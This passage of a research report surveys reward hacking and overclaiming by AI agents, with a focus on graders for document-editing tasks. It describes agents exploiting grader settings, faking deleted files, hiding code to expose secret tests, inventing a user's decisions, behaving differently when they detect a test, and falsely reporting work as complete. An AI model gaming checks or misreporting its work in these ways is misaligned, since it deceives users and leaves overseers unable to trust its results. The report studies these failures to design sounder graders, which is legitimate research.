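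Z.ai's team changed the drawing program to close the loopholes and make the layout measurements more accurate. The share of pages with the correct 16:9 shape rose from 40 to 92 percent during the work, and human evaluators preferred GLM-5's slides to those of the older GLM-4.5 in 67.5 percent of comparisons. The shortcuts evidently didn't ruin the final model. *GLM-5* illustrates them but doesn't report how often they occurred, so they could have been anything from a minor oddity to a serious obstacle.

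A related case involves SVG, a format that describes a drawing in text. In *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation* (2025), the grader drew the model's file and compared the picture with a target. It took the picture's size from the file's viewBox setting, which the model wrote. The model learned to declare a canvas one unit wide and one unit high, so the grader drew a picture with most of the detail missing and gave it an artificially high score. The researchers fixed this by drawing every file at the size of the target image. In another setup, where the model drew from a written description, they had to remove text that spelled out the description inside the picture, a shortcut similar to passing a keyword check by typing the keyword.

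In the SVG case, the grader relied on a setting that the agent controlled. Office files have many such settings. For instance, a grader that converts a workbook to images may draw only the print area, so an agent could hide a damaged table by changing the print area, without editing any cells.

*AeSlides* (2026), which also trains models to lay out slides, reports reward hacking both with measured rules and with a model as the judge. It concludes that designers can usually diagnose and correct shortcuts that exploit rules, but that shortcuts that exploit a model judge are harder to trace. That fits the GLM-5 and SVG cases, where someone could see from the output what had gone wrong and change one part of the grader. Two other papers also report exploits of model judges. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent won false passes by filling its outputs with complicated code. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based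 Reinforcement Learning* (2026), scores from a weak judge rose much faster than scores from a stronger panel.

*CogEvol* (2026) trains a model to make slides and interactive teaching pages. When a user asks for a control such as a slider, the judge checks for it in the page's source, with the styling removed, rather than relying on the model's claim that it built one. The researchers also rescore all their earlier models whenever they change the reward. Otherwise a stricter grader would make a better model look worse, and a developer might be tempted to keep the lax grader.

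### Deleted documents and hand-written answers

Probably the most striking set of plausible files came from TMAX-9B, an agent from Ivison and colleagues. After its reinforcement learning was finished, it was tested on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of work in a terminal. One task was to extract invoice values from a folder of financial documents into a table. The agent accidentally deleted the original documents, then created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the table by hand.

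The agent's reasoning shows that it knew the files were gone and that it could not complete the task properly. It went ahead because "the task evaluation likely checks the final state", and it thought it knew from its earlier analysis what the table should contain. An honest agent would have stopped and told the user about the deletion. A user who received the folder might not have noticed until they opened one of the documents.

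The benchmark's grader gave the attempt a score of zero. A preservation check would also have caught the placeholders, because their contents differed from those of the original documents. This was one of only two clear cases that Ivison and colleagues found in what they call a light check. They don't say how often the same model behaved this way before training, so the case shows that a trained agent can fake documents with a grader in mind, but not that training taught it to.

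Ivison and colleagues' training data gives some reason for suspicion. A language model reviewed the 14,601 tasks they first generated and judged that 76.4 percent had graders too weak to enforce a correct solution and that another 10.9 percent gave away the answer or the tests. The researchers had the model repair the tasks it could, dropped about 1,000 and trained on the rest.

They also trained a copy of the agent on the unrepaired tasks, which comes closer than any other evidence here to measuring how weak graders affect training. On Terminal-Bench Lite, an easier version of the test, the model scored 49.4 percent before training, 59.8 after training on the unrepaired tasks, and 65.6 after training on the repaired ones. On the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, the scores were 20.5, 27.3 and 29.6 in the same order, and the difference between the last two is too small to distinguish from noise.

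Ivison and colleagues think the repairs helped because the model relied less on shortcuts. That's plausible, but the repairs also removed leaked answers and dropped bad tasks, so stronger graders may not account for all of the improvement. More surprisingly, the agent learned a lot from the weak graders. About two-thirds of the improvement on the easier test came from tasks that mostly had inadequate graders. An agent will often do the real work even when a fake would pass. Weak graders seem to waste some of the training and only occasionally teach a bad habit.

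### What happens in coding

Most of the evidence about reward hacking in training comes from coding, where agents have had more training and graders are easier to study. Coding is a useful analogy for document editing, but code has tests to run, while a document's reader may care about many things that no test covers. The shortcuts also differ. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists agents that retrieve the original fix from the internet, read leaked records of it, or change the tests. Copying a fix is what CAISI calls solution contamination, whereas most false passes in document editing look more like grader gaming.

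*The Verification Horizon* points out that designers can remove the leaks they know about before training begins, but an agent may find shortcuts nobody anticipated as it improves. A grader that was good enough at first may therefore become inadequate during training. The same should be true for agents that edit documents.

Tan and colleagues credit Xiaomi's team with the practice behind their format gate, and the team's own report, *MiMo-V2.6*, describes a wider set of defences. For office-style tasks, code checks the format of the files, and further checks test for unintended changes to unrelated files. The team also writes fake solutions that look correct, to test whether the grader accepts them. However, the report's detailed examples of hacking by the agents themselves all come from code repair. In one, the agent had to fix a bug in a program called pytest, and it installed a newer version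 to read the published fix.

For coding tasks, the team used a separate agent to search each training environment for exploits, repeating the search after every round of repairs until it found no more. During training, another model inspected the attempts and set the reward of any confirmed hack to zero before the advantages were calculated. In the example with eight attempts, if this inspection caught the five plausible files, the surface grader would produce the same advantages as the content grader. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2 percent of attempts throughout training. This figure includes only the hacks that inspectors caught, and 68 percent of the training tasks were coding while only 12 percent were general tool use, so it is weak evidence of how often agents fake documents.

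The problem is harder if the agent learns what graders reward in general, rather than one particular trick. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in training, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty, and the other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Then they gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

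The late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9 percent when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The model's behavior therefore came to depend much more on what it had learned about the grader as training went on. These figures come from the training of a single model, which is now old. Højmark and colleagues found the same upward trend in choices of coding style on average across 14 tests, though its strength varied between tests.

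Højmark and colleagues also collect signs of similar behaviour in newer models. Anthropic reports that early training versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and tailored their work to it. The evaluation group METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol hiding code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. Højmark and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic as evidence that training on open reward hacking makes models behave worse in unfamiliar situations.

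One of the hand-picked o3 examples closely resembles document editing. The model added code unrelated to the task because a grading script in its working folder searched for that pattern. An agent that had learned the same habit would type "20,075,477" into a spare cell if it expected a keyword search, and would correct the chart if it expected someone to read the chart's data. Fixing the grader would then improve the agent's work only where the agent expected that grader to be used.

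## Do agents report work they have not done?

Agents falsely report work as done often enough that a grader cannot treat a closing report as proof of an edit. In one test of long reviews, agents left files unread in two-thirds of runs, and about four in five of the reports from those runs omitted this. More than a third of the reports sampled from real coding sessions contained a false or unsupported claim. Neither figure comes from document editing.

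### Checking a report claim by claim

Suppose an agent finishes OBM-032 and reports that it corrected California's January total in the workbook, updated the slide's chart and checked that the other states' figures were unchanged. A grader can test the first two claims by reading the files, but needs the log to test the third, because checking a figure doesn't change the files.

Overclaiming means reporting work as done when the record of the agent's actions shows it was not. An agent can therefore overclaim even if its file is perfect. If it never looked at the other states, its third claim is false, but the grader should still pass the edit.

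Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, applied this kind of comparison to SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions between developers and coding agents. They checked 435 reports against the preceding conversation and tool records. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports, or 37 percent. These claims included miscounts and wrong explanations of a bug as well as overclaiming.

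Yang and colleagues also sorted 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Of these, 69 percent overstated what the work had achieved, often after the agent had done some real work. One agent updated a form, got a successful build and reported "All changes are in place", but other controls on the same page still had the old text boxes. Another passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent its changes to the wrong branch. An agent editing documents might similarly report success after correcting the workbook but not the chart, or after saving the corrected deck in the wrong folder.

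### OverclaimBench

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a test built around long but feasible tasks. Agents review a collection of files and write a one-page brief, in which they must state how they scoped the review. Three of the five scenarios involve code: a security audit, an infrastructure review and a release check. The other two involve text, one with 240 mathematical proofs and the other with 519 documents from a software team's backlog. Every collection is small enough for the proprietary models to take in at once.

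The study covered twelve models, eight proprietary and four with downloadable weights, and usually ran each one 20 times on each scenario. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. A file counted as opened, or "touched", if the agent's tool output contained at least one line unique to that file. Reading by subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts) counted too. This rule is lenient because an agent could get credit for opening a 500-line file after reading one line of it.

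Even so, agents left at least one file unopened in 774 runs, or 67.9 percent. A language model then compared the brief and the final message from each of these runs with the list of unopened files. In 52.8 percent of the incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review. In another 27.5 percent it didn't mention the gap, and in 19.6 percent it admitted it. The first two groups, counted together as misleading reports, made up 80.4 percent of the incomplete runs, ranging from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6-luna.

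In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs but reported reading all of them in full. Omissions can be harder to spot. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a program, but did not mention that it had never opened 85 of them.

Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files, such as a fraud alarm whose response was switched off. They checked how many of these the agents missed:

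| Coverage and report | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, and claimed to be complete | 409 | 58.2% |
| Incomplete, gap not mentioned | 213 | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, gap admitted | 152 | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of those that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap did worst, partly because many of them were reviewing the proofs, where the errors were harder to find. Difficulty may also distort the 1.8 ratio, which pools easier and harder scenarios. But skipping files clearly matters. Agents reported a defect 83.2 percent of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8 percent of the time when they hadn't.

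The model that judged the reports assessed each incomplete run eight times and gave the same verdict every time for 91 percent of them, although those verdicts could still be wrong. A bigger reservation is that the researchers designed the collections to be demanding, because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. The two-thirds figure therefore describes long, tedious reviews and shouldn't be applied to an agent's ordinary work.

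### Real coding sessions

The largest study of ordinary work in this report is *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), which the research organisation Transluce published in August. It covers 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and from Transluce's own use of coding agents. Following a rubric, the language model Claude Opus 5 read each transcript, listed what the agent had told the user, looked for the evidence, and assessed whether a reasonable user would come away with too favourable a picture, which Transluce calls overselling.

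The rubric counted a case as severe if the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going live. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then argued against each severe verdict to remove false alarms. Transluce found severe overselling in 1.8 percent of the public SWE-chat sessions and 0.1 percent of its own, so the often-quoted figure of 2 percent applies to the public sessions. The rate across both sets is about 1 percent. With milder cases included, the rates were 34.7 percent for SWE-chat and 5.7 percent for Transluce's own sessions.

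In one of the severe cases, an agent was supposed to interview a user about a planned feature and save the answers in a file that other agents would treat as settled. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent made up an answer to each question, saved them as the user's decisions and presented a summary. When the user asked where the answers had come from, it admitted it had been "effectively making up all the decisions myself".

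The 34.7 percent is close to the 37 percent from Yang and colleagues, but both come largely from the same dataset, so the second study does not independently confirm the first. Most of those sessions used Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have replaced. Transluce found lies of omission hard to detect because the judge had to check the whole transcript, so it may have undercounted reports that leave a problem out.

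### Developers' own tests

Anthropic and OpenAI track this behaviour too. According to Smyth and colleagues, the Claude 5 system cards (safety reports that accompany the models) include scores for false claims of completion. Anthropic also acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic.

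*AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) recounts an older result from OpenAI's own tests, in which the o3 model answered 86.7 percent of the time when asked about images that had been deleted. OpenAI later trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came after that change, yet 93.6 percent of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were misleading. The training may have helped with broken tools and missing inputs but not with long reviews where nothing is broken.

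Scores like these are harder to interpret if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, 43 percent of transcripts showed signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice, compared with 32 percent for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how this changed the model's behaviour. A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests the effect can be large, though it took only a few days and its author calls it very tentative. Claude Fable 5.2, the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of attempts at one task, but in only 7 percent when the prompt mentioned a benchmark of agent behaviour.

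### How far this carries over to documents

Unlike a review, an edit leaves evidence in the file. If an agent says it corrected a chart and didn't, a target check can show that the claim is false. False claims about edits should therefore be easier to catch than false claims about reading, but that doesn't mean agents make them less often.

The findings about claims of checking apply more directly to document editing. An agent that reports "I confirmed that nothing else changed" after editing a 40-sheet workbook is claiming to have reviewed it, and it has the same reason to skip the tedious part as an agent with 240 proofs to read. I expect such claims to be the least reliable sentences in a document agent's report, though the studies above don't test this.

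Numbers in a report can also differ from those in the work. peralice found that Fable 5.2 had described its solutions with numbers that differed slightly but materially from those in its code. The model's account was so convincing that the graders seemed to be at fault at first. An agent editing a document could do the same by reporting the approved 20,075,477 MWh while the chart still shows 20,705,477.

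An overclaim can also appear in the edited file itself. The invented decisions were in a saved file, and the briefs in OverclaimBench included false statements about their own scope. An office agent might add a change log to a workbook and mark every row "Verified". A grader that opened the right workbook but looked for that word would still be accepting the agent's report as evidence.

### Why agents overclaim

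The most innocent explanation for a false report is that the agent has lost track of what it did. *DocOps* (2026), a benchmark of document operations, describes agents that lose track of a document's state over many edits and accept plausible results without checking the formulas. Such an agent could report success in good faith. Delegation may make this worse, because the main agent sees only what its subagents pass back. When Smyth and colleagues required six models to use subagents, incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 81 to 94 percent.

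Losing track of progress is a poor explanation for the agent that opened one proof out of 240. Agents that lose track should overlook small gaps much more easily than enormous ones, yet those that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it.

A habit of writing confident summaries fits that pattern better. An agent may write the closing message that usually follows a review, regardless of what it did in this one. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof, it sometimes restated the faulty step in its correct form and then reported that it had checked every line. Models also differ in how they mislead. Grok-4.6 explicitly claimed completeness in 10 percent of its incomplete reviews and did not mention the gap in 66 percent. For Qwen3.8-27B, the figures were 74 and 9 percent. This looks more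 like a difference in writing style than in memory.

Training may teach agents to claim work they have not done, because a grader that rewards apparent success penalizes honest reports of failure. OpenAI blamed this kind of grader for o3's false claims about its actions. But Smyth and colleagues point out that agents could develop the habit even if no false report was ever rewarded. If the training tasks were so easy that agents always did the work, "I checked every file" would always have been true, and agents would never have learned to leave it out when it was false. Smyth and colleagues did not test either explanation.

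Some agents misreport their work despite having the relevant facts. In another example from Zhang, an agent converting a set of software tests noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test. It then told the user "Integration Tests Converted", with a tick, and didn't mention the removal in the part of the summary about that file. This is good evidence that the agent knew about the removal, but weaker evidence that it meant to deceive, because it dismissed the loss as minor in the same reasoning. The 1.8 percent rate doesn't measure knowing deception either, since a case could be severe because of its consequences alone.

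A few experiments could separate these explanations. Before the agent writes its report, a program could show it a list of the files it opened or changed. If overclaiming then disappeared, lost state would be the likely cause. If the agent still overclaimed, the cause would have to be how it writes reports. To test for deception, researchers could tell one group of agents that somebody will compare the report with the log, and tell another group only to double-check their work. If only the first group improved, that would suggest that the agents respond to the risk of being caught. To test whether training is the cause, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same tasks and base the reward partly on the report's accuracy for only one of them.

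### What a grader can use

A grader should give no credit for a statement that the edit is complete. It can use the agent's report to find where the agent worked, such as a chart moved to another slide. But it must also check the places the report doesn't mention, because the fault in a misleading report is so often an omission.

An agent's admission that it left work undone deserves more trust than its claim of success, since it usually gains nothing by inventing a failure. In one OverclaimBench run, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and called 113 unread ones the main gap in its findings, so a user would know to check those. An admission still shouldn't decide the grade for an edit, because an agent may have corrected a chart properly even if it says it couldn't confirm how the chart displays.

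When the user asked for a check, such as comparing every state's figure with the source, the grader needs the log to confirm that the agent did it. A language model can help compare the agent's report with the log. Yang and colleagues built a detector that checks each claim against the records, and it caught 87 percent of the unfaithful claims in their sample. About 9 percent of its alarms were false. The same model caught only 60 percent when it was just asked to find unfaithful claims. The detector is accurate enough to flag reports for a closer look or to contribute to a separate honesty score, but not to grade the edit itself.

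## Can a model with a rubric tell a real edit from a plausible one?

A language model with a rubric can tell a real edit from a plausible one if the model can see where the two files differ and the rubric covers that difference. If either condition fails, the plausible file can earn full marks. Studies of training on written answers show that models learn to exploit both what the grader can't see and what the rubric doesn't cover.

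### How a rubric becomes a score

A rubric judge is a language model that scores a submission against a written list of criteria. Each criterion has a weight, and the judge decides whether the submission meets it. The score is a weighted average of these verdicts:

score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Suppose correcting the workbook has a weight of 3, correcting the chart 2, and clear formatting 1. An agent that does everything except correct the chart scores 4/6, or 0.67.

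*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses such scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. For each medical or science question, a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria from a reference answer and labelled each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. Some rubrics also list faults to avoid. Under the formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a submission earns a fault's weight by avoiding it. An agent that returns the starting file unchanged earns all of this credit, as it does with preservation checks.

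The main attraction of a rubric judge is that it can accept a correct conclusion in words that the grader's designer never anticipated.

### What the judge can see

Many judges never open the file. They read text that a program has extracted from it, or look at images of its pages.

Extracted text usually contains the words and displayed numbers but not the formulas or styles. Page images show the layout and charts but not hidden sheets, and a real Word list looks the same in them as one made with the typed markers that Park and colleagues describe.

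A judge with tools can open the file, read the formula in a cell, look at the workbook behind a chart, and compare both with the starting file if it has a copy. But it also has to understand what it reads. Shaik and colleagues found that even the top systems performed poorly on questions about the contents of office files, although stronger models have come out since. Designers should therefore compare a tool-using judge with human raters before relying on it. For facts with one exact answer, such as the value in a cell, they can also use a short program to check the criterion.

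### Two rubrics for the California task

A designer in a hurry might write this rubric for OBM-032:

1. The workbook shows the corrected January total for California.
2. The slides show the corrected total.
3. The conclusions agree with the corrected total.
4. The chart is clear and well formatted.

A stronger rubric follows the obligations that Wu and Wu set out for the task:

1. The review workbook gives California's total for January 2024 as 20,075,477 MWh.
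2. The cell with that total contains a formula, as it did in the starting file.
3. The chart's own data gives 20,075,477 for that month.
4. The workbook embedded behind the chart gives 20,075,477 for that month.
5. Every conclusion that depends on the total agrees with 20,075,477.
6. The raw source records match the starting file.
7. The workbook's figures for other states and months match the starting file.
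8. Everything else in both files matches the starting files.

The table below shows scores for five invented bad submissions and a correct one, with all criteria weighted equally. The weak rubric's judge sees page images, and the strong rubric's judge has tools and the starting files. Neither judge makes a mistake.

| Submission | Weak rubric | Strong rubric | Strong criteria not met |
|---|---|---|---|
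| Unchanged files | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1, 3, 4, 5 |
| Rebuilt files: figures corrected, chart pasted as a picture, formulas gone | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2, 3, 4, 8 |
| Workbook and conclusions corrected, chart left alone | 1.00 | 0.75 | 3, 4 |
| Everything corrected, but a typed number replaces the formula | 1.00 | 0.88 | 2 |
| Everything corrected, but the agent also rewrote some raw records | 1.00 | 0.88 | 6 |
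| Correct edit | 1.00 | 1.00 | None |

Four of the five bad submissions get full marks under the weak rubric. The deck with the old chart passes because its written conclusions contain the new number, so the slides do "show the corrected total". The other three pass because no criterion mentions formulas, chart data or raw records. A more capable judge would give the same scores, because they are correct under this rubric.

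The strong rubric separates all five from the correct edit, but only if a pass requires meeting every criterion. With a pass mark of 0.8, the typed number and the rewritten records would still pass. The unchanged files earn half marks because half of the criteria were already met before any editing.

Without tools, the strong rubric loses much of its value, because a judge that sees only page images has to guess about criteria 2, 3 and 4. The typed number passes again if the judge assumes those criteria are met, and the correct edit is rejected along with it if the judge marks them as unmet.

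### How training exploits a weak judge

Judges also make mistakes, and training can make those mistakes more common. In the training studies described below, judges scored models' text answers rather than edited office files, so the percentages may not carry over to documents.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, researchers at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to answer medical and science questions. They trained it separately with two judges, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the answers with the same rubrics, but its scores did not affect the reward. On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of the medical criteria and 76 percent of the science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92 percent in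 both fields.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. They then measured what share of these, by weight, all three panel models rejected:

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the panel's grades, most of the newly earned credit was therefore undeserved by the end of training with GPT-4o-mini. Those grades could also be wrong, but an independent medical benchmark showed a similar pattern. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini scored highest on it at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving.

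The researchers sorted 53,447 of these undeserved credits by cause. In 36 percent of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. In 35 percent, the judge gave credit for something that the answer only implied or left out. In the other 29 percent, it matched too loosely, for example by accepting an answer on the right topic that did not make the required claim. GPT-4o-mini produced about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of causes was nearly the same for both.

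The grading instructions had told every judge to answer no if any part of a criterion was unmet, so telling a judge to be strict isn't enough. Splitting the criterion is safer. Given "The workbook and the chart show 20,075,477", a judge may pass an edit that corrected only the workbook, so the strong rubric lists the two places separately. That rubric's last criterion, "everything else", has the same weakness because it covers hundreds of objects. A program that compares the two files would check them better than a judge.

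A panel of three frontier models is expensive to run throughout training, but the researchers also found a cheaper warning sign that needs only the model being trained. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap closely tracked the panel's scores, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak score. GPT-4o-mini's score gave no such warning because it kept rising almost to the end.

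### When the rubric leaves something out

A stronger judge reduced the errors but could not make up for an incomplete rubric. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel of three models compared the trained model's answers with those of the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent when it judged overall quality without the rubric.

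The trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness on a seven-point scale, but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The judges' preference for shorter answers may explain part of the reversal, though not the lower marks for correctness. Overall quality fell less with the stronger training judge than with GPT-4o-mini, by 0.95 points compared with 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 compared with 1.65 in science.

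A likely cause is that the rubrics mostly rewarded adding things. Criteria for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, made up 90.2 percent of the weight, while criteria for being correct or leaving something out made up 8.6 percent. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, and the share of correctness and omission criteria they met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The researchers note that this is a correlation and that they did not test the effect of changing the balance.

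The weak rubric for OBM-032 has the same imbalance, because all four of its criteria reward something that appears in the files. Training on it would reward an agent for putting the new figure everywhere but not for leaving the raw records alone. This kind of gap could do more harm in editing than in answering questions, because preservation matters more in editing.

### Planting a bias to watch hacking start

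Real judges have many biases, which makes it hard to tell which one a model has exploited. To avoid this problem, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In their system, CHERRL, one judge scores each answer normally. Another adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer contains a chosen feature: certain words, a phrase of blessing, praise for itself, or a particular format. The model trains on the combined score. Because the researchers record the normal score separately, they can see when the reward keeps rising but the quality does not.

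They trained Qwen3-4B with each of the four biases on two datasets, one of instruction-following tasks and one of health questions. Hacking emerged in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It started earlier when the feature favoured by the bias already tended to appear in good answers. In the instruction-following data, the favoured words were slightly more common in successful answers, and the model was exploiting them by step 116. Self-praise was much less common in successful answers, and hacking started only at step 478.

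Training with a bias for self-praise could seriously harm the model's performance. On the health benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with this one. But a general test could miss the problem. The model trained on instruction-following tasks with the same bias scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of general requests, compared with 10.3 before training.

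Wang, Hao and colleagues also built an agent that looks for the start of hacking in training logs. It sees the prompts, answers, rubrics and combined scores, but not the separate quality scores. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses the shortcut, counts how often it appears, then narrows down the step at which it took off. Across the six runs, its best version missed the reference starting points by a total of 120 steps, compared with 198 to 420 for versions of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately detected no hacking in three of the six runs. Each run contained only one planted hack, so these results don't show how often the detector would raise a false alarm or how it would cope with several biases at once.

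If the pattern held for documents, agents would first exploit features that usually accompany good work, perhaps including a tidy change log. Careful agents probably write one more often than careless ones, so a judge that favoured change logs might soon get them from agents that had barely edited the document.

### Answers that praise themselves

Models have also learned to praise their own answers when nobody planted a bias. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions, with another copy of the model as the judge. In early experiments, the model added lines such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which misled the judge into giving high scores. In one example, a user asked for a few jokes about numbers for a kindergarten class. The model added a note after each joke on how it met the requirements, then revised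 one joke and printed the whole set again.

The researchers fine-tuned the judge on verdicts from human experts, which raised its agreement with the experts from 0.515 to 0.728 on the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect. They also added two criteria to every rubric. The response had to be free of odd artifacts, such as long self-evaluations, and it had to be complete, without a cut-off last sentence.

He and colleagues say the added criteria fully addressed the problem in their experiments, and that the padding returned when they removed the criteria. They support this with examples but don't report how often the padding appeared with and without the criteria. The criteria also cover only the tricks the researchers had already noticed.

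Their comparison of scoring rules is also relevant to the table above, where seriously flawed edits scored 0.88. A model rewarded only when it met every criterion averaged 58.1 percent on their benchmark, while one given partial credit averaged 53.6 percent. But the partial-credit model did better on instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation, scoring 64.4 percent against 56.4 percent.

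A designer can hide the agent's closing message from the judge, but the judge will still see any self-praise the agent wrote into the file. A rubric criterion against self-evaluation would help. A strict comparison with the starting file would also catch this text, even if nobody had anticipated it, because the user didn't ask for it.

### Attacking the rubric before training

Training on thousands of tasks requires thousands of rubrics, and language models often write them. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests how easily a dishonest answer can exploit these rubrics. It contains 169 impossible tasks, each with a packet of evidence and a certificate that lists the claims an answer may and may not make. On 45 cases selected as a stress test, these attacks succeeded at least 36 percent of the time whichever model wrote the rubrics, but never against rubrics that followed the certificates.

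The exact rates are less certain. One model's rate was 33.3, 75.6 or 66.7 percent depending on how the researchers configured the system that checked for exploitation, even though the rubrics, attacks and judge scores stayed the same. The gap between these rubrics and the certificate-based ones is therefore better evidence than any single percentage.

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for weaknesses in a rubric before training begins. Their system, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric written by a language model. An attacker model tries to write a bad answer that meets every criterion. If the usual judge gives it full marks and an independent judge confirms a serious defect, another model repairs the rubric. The system keeps the repair only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer model finds that the valid criteria are intact. It then attacks the new version,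 for up to seven rounds.

In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but says it is in Asia. The original rubric checked only the capital's name, so the answer got full marks until the repaired rubric also checked the location.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. RubricArmor's rubrics identified the better answer in 77.1 percent of pairs, against 70.1 percent for unrepaired rubrics and 74.0 percent for the best rival method. In one test, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so most of the improvement came from better criteria. In reinforcement learning, RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, though sometimes by less than a point. The method still relies on a model to confirm each defect, so that model's mistakes can end up in the rubric.

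When the attacker only described a possible defect instead of writing a complete bad answer, accuracy fell to 71.7 percent, barely better than with no repair. This suggests that for documents, the attacker should produce actual files. Against the weak OBM-032 rubric, it could submit a deck with corrected conclusions and the old chart. The repair would then replace "The slides show the corrected total" with a criterion about the chart's data. Nobody has yet tested RubricArmor this way.

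### Dropping criteria at random

A repaired rubric still gives the model a fixed target throughout training. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random selection of criteria at each training step, so a stock phrase that satisfies one criterion earns nothing when that criterion is missing. It grades all attempts at the same question with the same reduced rubric, which keeps their scores comparable, and uses the full rubric for the final evaluation.

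Researchers trained Qwen3 models on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and used a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to check whether the models were really improving. When training used all the rubric criteria, the largest model's medical score from Claude peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then fell, while its score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72 percent. Dropping about half of the criteria raised the average score from Claude over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2 to 30.1 percent in medicine, and from 50.4 to 57.4 percent in science.

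Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. The largest model's science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Peak scores were similar with and without it. Rates between 30 and 50 percent worked best. At 60 percent, the medical score was slightly worse than with no dropout, probably because too little of the rubric remained.

Most of these results come from a single training run, and the one repeated setting shows how much chance can matter. For the mid-sized model in medicine, two runs with half of the criteria dropped averaged 26.2 and 23.1 percent, against 23.2 percent without dropout, so only the first showed a gain. The seven-point gain in science is more convincing, but it also needs repeating.

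Rubrics often state the same requirement more than once, which weakens random dropping. If three criteria repeat a requirement and each has a 50 percent chance of being dropped, all three disappear only 12.5 percent of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues tried grouping similar criteria and dropping each group as a unit. This improved the stronger judge's scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in the six comparisons they report. But the largest gain came from the repeated setting, and in that setting's other pair of runs, ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher.

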